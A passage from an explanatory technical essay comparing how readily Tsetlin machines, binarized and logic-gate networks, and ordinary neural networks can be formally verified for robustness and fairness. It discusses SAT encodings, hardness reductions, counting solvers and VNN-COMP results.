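There is a general argument that logical models should be easier for a solver to verify than neural networks. An ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by real-valued weights and passes the sums through many layers, so a single intermediate value means little by itself. A trained Tsetlin machine is a list of ANDs and two counts of votes. It translates exactly into a propositional formula, and because the votes are whole numbers, rounding cannot make the formula that the solver checks differ from the machine that runs.

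Separate patterns also allow a quick test that needs no solver. Flipping an input bit can change only the monomials that contain it, and each of those changes P − Q by at most one. If no word occurs in more than 60 monomials of a review machine, any review with a lead of at least 61 votes is 1-robust. For larger ε, the lead must exceed the sum of the ε largest counts. A review with a smaller lead may still be robust, so this test would settle only the clearest cases. Przybysz and colleagues don't use it, but it is probably the best reason to expect the model's structure to make verification easier.

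Przybysz, Granmo and colleagues do not claim in their 2023 verification paper that Tsetlin machines are easier to verify than neural networks. They write that Tsetlin machines use "self-contained patterns", whereas neural networks intertwine their patterns, and that the resulting formula helps people check for unfair, biased or erroneous decisions. They call the machines' robustness "competitive" with that of BNNs and warn that solving time can grow exponentially. In *Drop Clause* (2023), which Granmo co-wrote, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues name transparency as the crucial advantage of logic-based learning. These remarks about transparency do not justify attributing the claim of easier verification to Granmo.

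*Drop Clause* also mentions that BNNs have an exact propositional form. Exact translation and freedom from rounding are therefore advantages of two-valued models in general, including neural networks such as BNNs. The Tsetlin machine's remaining distinction is its flat list of separate monomials.

### Easy to translate, hard to solve

Przybysz and colleagues say the worst case is exponential because SAT is NP-hard. This does not quite prove that verifying Tsetlin machines is hard, because easy problems can also be written as SAT formulas. Proving it would require turning a known hard problem into a question about a Tsetlin machine.

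A suitable problem is whether an OR of ANDs is true for every input. It is coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Make each of the m ANDs a positive monomial.
2. Add m negative monomials of the form x1 ∧ ¬x1. They never match, so Q is always 0.
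3. P is then at least 1 exactly when some AND is true, so P > Q exactly when the whole formula is true.

The machine is always positive exactly when the formula is always true. For example, x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2) gives a machine that is negative only at (0,0), and adding ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 to the formula makes the machine positive everywhere. Contradictory monomials are allowed here because training can produce them. Under Granmo's tie rule, one would replace two of the negative monomials with x1 and ¬x1. Exactly one of these matches each input, so Q is always 1 and the machine is positive exactly when P is at least 1.

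Checking equivalence is hard for the same reason. A second machine with x1 and ¬x1 on the positive side and two contradictory monomials on the negative side classifies every input as positive. The two machines are therefore equivalent exactly when the formula is always true. The problem is also in coNP, because a single input on which two machines differ disproves equivalence and can be checked quickly.

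Checking robustness is just as hard if ε can be as large as d. If an input makes one of the ANDs true, the machine is d-robust at that input exactly when the formula is always true. With ε fixed at five, however, the number of altered inputs grows only polynomially with d, so checking them all counts as easy in complexity theory, although a digit image still has trillions of them.

Reading the monomials cannot replace a solver. The more accurate of the two review machines tested for robustness has 1,000 monomials with an average of 173 literals each, or 173,000 literals. Reading them once, at one literal per second, would take about 48 hours. *Drop Clause* bases its case for interpretability on people's skill with flat, short AND-rules, but these monomials are flat and long. Even someone who memorized them would have to work out which ones can match at the same time, because the vote depends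 on that.

### Binarized networks and solvers that count

Most of the 2023 formula consists of counters, a problem that researchers working on BNNs had already faced. In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues encoded each neuron's count as clauses. In 2020 Jia and Rinard instead modified the solver to keep each count as a single constraint and handle it directly. Their program, MiniSatCS, could handle networks with thousands of neurons. But standard proof formats could not express its reasoning, so nobody could independently check its answer when it reported that no counterexample existed.

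In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added checkable proofs. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, accepts constraints of this form:

y ↔ (at least k of the literals l1, …, ln are true)

For each constraint, the solver tracks how many literals are true and how many are undecided. Once k are true, y must be true. If fewer than k are true or undecided, y must be false. If y is true and exactly k literals are true or undecided, every undecided literal must be true. The solver needs no extra variables for the running count.

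Yang and colleagues tested the solver on the 125 unsatisfiable queries in a BNN robustness benchmark, with a limit of 500 seconds per query.

| Solver | Treatment of counts | Solved | Solved with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Expanded into clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | Linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Built in | 125 | 124 |

During development, the proofs also exposed a bug that made the new solver draw wrong conclusions from some counts. Yang and colleagues say ordinary testing would not easily have found it.

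A Tsetlin machine's vote is one constraint of this kind. P > Q means that P − Q ≥ 1, and adding n/2 to both sides gives

P + (n/2 − Q) ≥ n/2 + 1

Of the n/2 negative monomials, n/2 − Q do not match. The machine's output is therefore positive exactly when the matching positive monomials and the non-matching negative ones total at least n/2 + 1. In the toy film-review machine, n = 4, so the threshold is three. The comment meets it because two positive monomials match and one negative monomial does not. Granmo's tie rule lowers the threshold to n/2.

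For a machine with 1,000 monomials, this single constraint replaces two sequential counters that together contain about two million clauses. The limit on flips becomes a second constraint, that at least d − ε bits stay unflipped. The ten-digit label needs one more constraint for each pair of classes. Class a beats class b when at least n + 1 of 2n literals are true. These literals are the matching positives of a, the matching negatives of b, the non-matching positives of b and the non-matching negatives of a.

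A monomial can also be written as a cardinality constraint, since an AND of k literals is true when at least k of them are true. A solver that handles these constraints can treat a Tsetlin machine as a binarized neural network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron reads only some of the inputs and outputs 1 only if they all have the required values.

A solver with built-in counting could therefore plausibly verify much larger Tsetlin machines than Glucose did in 2023, but this is only a prediction, because Yang and colleagues ran their tests on BNNs. Przybysz and colleagues ran out of memory with the 2020 solver, but they don't say whether they gave it the votes as single constraints or as counters already expanded into clauses. Only single constraints would have used the solver's built-in counting. They named optimized solvers of this kind as future work, but it is unclear whether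 anyone has tried again, and for now the tools for BNNs are better tested.

### Logic gate networks

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose neurons are two-input logic gates such as NAND and XOR. Training determines which gate each neuron uses, while the wiring is random and fixed. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class with the most gates switched on, so its output depends on a count of votes, as in a Tsetlin machine.

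Kresse and colleagues checked global properties, which cover every possible pair of similar inputs rather than only the inputs near one example. Because no useful classifier is robust at every input, they required all inputs similar to a given one to receive the same label only if its winning class has more than a share κ of the active output gates. For fairness, two inputs are similar if they describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. The solver receives two copies of the network and searches for a pair that breaks the rule. A binary search then finds the smallest κ for which no such pair exists.

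They used five tabular tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk from seven to 16 features, and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Within an eight-hour limit, the fairness checks for gender and ethnicity succeeded on all models except most of the German Credit ones with more than 100 gates per layer. However, the robustness guarantees for the Adult income data were empty at the two largest permitted changes, because no input reached the confidence at which the guarantees began.

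Kresse and colleagues found that solving time depended mainly on the size of the output layer. It rose only a little when they enlarged the earlier layers and kept 150 output gates, but substantially when they enlarged the output layer instead. Enlarging the output layer also improved accuracy more, to 83.4% against 82.6% for the largest networks. Counting again seems to be the slow part, even though they used sorting networks instead of sequential counters. Tsetlin machines may have the same problem because they rely on large numbers of votes.

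Kresse and colleagues do not directly show that logic gate networks are easier to verify than ordinary neural networks. They omitted an experimental comparison with the closest earlier method because they could not reproduce its running times. They cite work by Biswas and Rajan on ordinary networks of similar accuracy, where a straightforward encoding verified only one network within three days. That result favours logic gate networks, but Biswas and Rajan required fairness at every confidence level, which is harder to satisfy.

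### Ordinary neural networks

Verification of ordinary neural networks has also improved a great deal. The leading tools calculate a range for each neuron that contains its value for every input in the region. If the output ranges rule out a wrong answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and checks those, usually many in parallel on a graphics processor.

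Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

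Some problems remain difficult. Konstantin Kaulen selected 60 queries of widely varying difficulty about networks trained to be provably robust, and the winning tool solved 38. On 45 queries about binarized networks for traffic signs, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Two-valued neurons evidently don't make a network easier to verify with tools designed for real-valued neurons.

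These figures are not directly comparable with the Tsetlin results, because most of the competition's image tasks allow every pixel to change slightly. Still, they make it hard to argue that real-valued weights put verification out of reach, especially since the 2023 solver finished none of its 200 five-flip queries on a Tsetlin machine with 2,000 monomials.

Verification is hard in the worst case for both Tsetlin machines and neural networks. The competition includes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns random logic formulas into neural networks with one hidden layer, much as the construction above turns formulas into Tsetlin machines, so the same hardness argument applies. Four tools still solved all 100 of his examples, which had up to 100 variables, so a hardness proof is weak evidence of how difficult verification will be in practice.

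The case for the logical approach is stronger on trust. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The main track had 1,135 such answers. Agate gave 955 of them, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one. The year before, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) recorded 62 across three tools.

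Rounding causes some of the difficulty. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because different hardware produced different outputs. For 2026 they fixed the software used for checking and required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. An output that missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of borderline cases still depends on how a computer runs the network. A Tsetlin machine has no such cases, because P and Q are the same on any correct computer and a stated rule settles ties.

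Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent programming errors or wrong formulas, though, as the four faults in the 2023 paper show. A checkable proof guards against errors in the solver, but not against a wrong formula. SAT solvers have an advantage here because they have long produced such proofs, whereas Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal. Przybysz and colleagues don't report any for their Tsetlin machines.

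### Weighted Tsetlin machines and perceptrons

The contrast between logic and neural networks is less sharp than the argument requires. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*, Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022) point out that a weighted Tsetlin machine does the same, with monomials in place of inputs. During training, a monomial's weight rises by one when it correctly matches an example and falls by one, but never below zero, when it incorrectly matches one. They argue that this rule is a special case of the gradient updates used to train neural networks.

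The word "equivalence" in the paper's title is stronger than the "resemblance" described in the abstract, and the comparison mainly concerns learning. The proofs that a monomial can learn suitable patterns cover only two-bit examples, and the extension to inputs of any length is left as a conjecture. For a trained machine, however, the similarity is exact, because its final decision is a perceptron's decision with monomials as the inputs.

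A perceptron that reads the input bits directly is very easy to verify, because flipping a bit changes the total by a known amount, whatever the other bits are. To find the worst ε flips, one can sort the bits by how far each flip would push the total towards the other answer and take the first ε. This requires no SAT solver, even if the weights are real numbers. A Tsetlin machine puts a layer of ANDs before the same kind of sum, so the effect of a flip depends on the other bits. The hardness proof relies on this layer. Ease of verification seems to depend more on how the parts of a model interact than on whether they are logical or numerical.

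### Newer Tsetlin machines

The 2023 encoding, as published, does not cover several versions of the Tsetlin machine, including the weighted one. It could handle weights by repeating each monomial according to its weight, but the sequential counters would grow quickly. RoundingSat and similar solvers accept weighted sums directly and would probably suit these machines better.

*The Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine* (2024) lists regression and convolutional machines among the main variants. A regression machine outputs a number, so the property to verify would have to be that the output stays within a range, rather than that the decision stays the same. A convolutional machine tests each monomial on every patch of an image and counts it as matching if it matches at least one. The encoding would need a variable for each monomial on each patch, and an OR over the patches for each monomial. A 28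 by 28 pixel image has 361 overlapping patches of 10 by 10 pixels, so 8,000 monomials would need about 2.9 million variables, before adding any to count the votes.

The 2023 paper probably already uses the convolutional version. Its Tsetlin machine that beat a BNN on corrupted digits had 8,000 monomials, T = 6,400, s = 5 and an accuracy of 99.3% on clean digits. Sharma and colleagues report the same settings and accuracy for a convolutional machine in *Drop Clause*. If it was the same model, the printed encoding would not apply to it, even if a solver could handle its size. The drop-clause method does not itself prevent the encoding from applying, because it switches off random monomials only during training and restores them all afterwards, leaving the trained machine in the usual form.

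*torchtsetlin* (2026), a software library, cites a "coalesced" machine in which several outputs share the same monomials. This could make the formula for ten digits smaller, because the solver would need to define each monomial only once. The graph version by Granmo and colleagues differs more from the 2023 encoding, which assumes a fixed row of bits. For a graph, one would first have to decide what counts as a small change, since an attacker might add or remove a connection as well as flip a bit.
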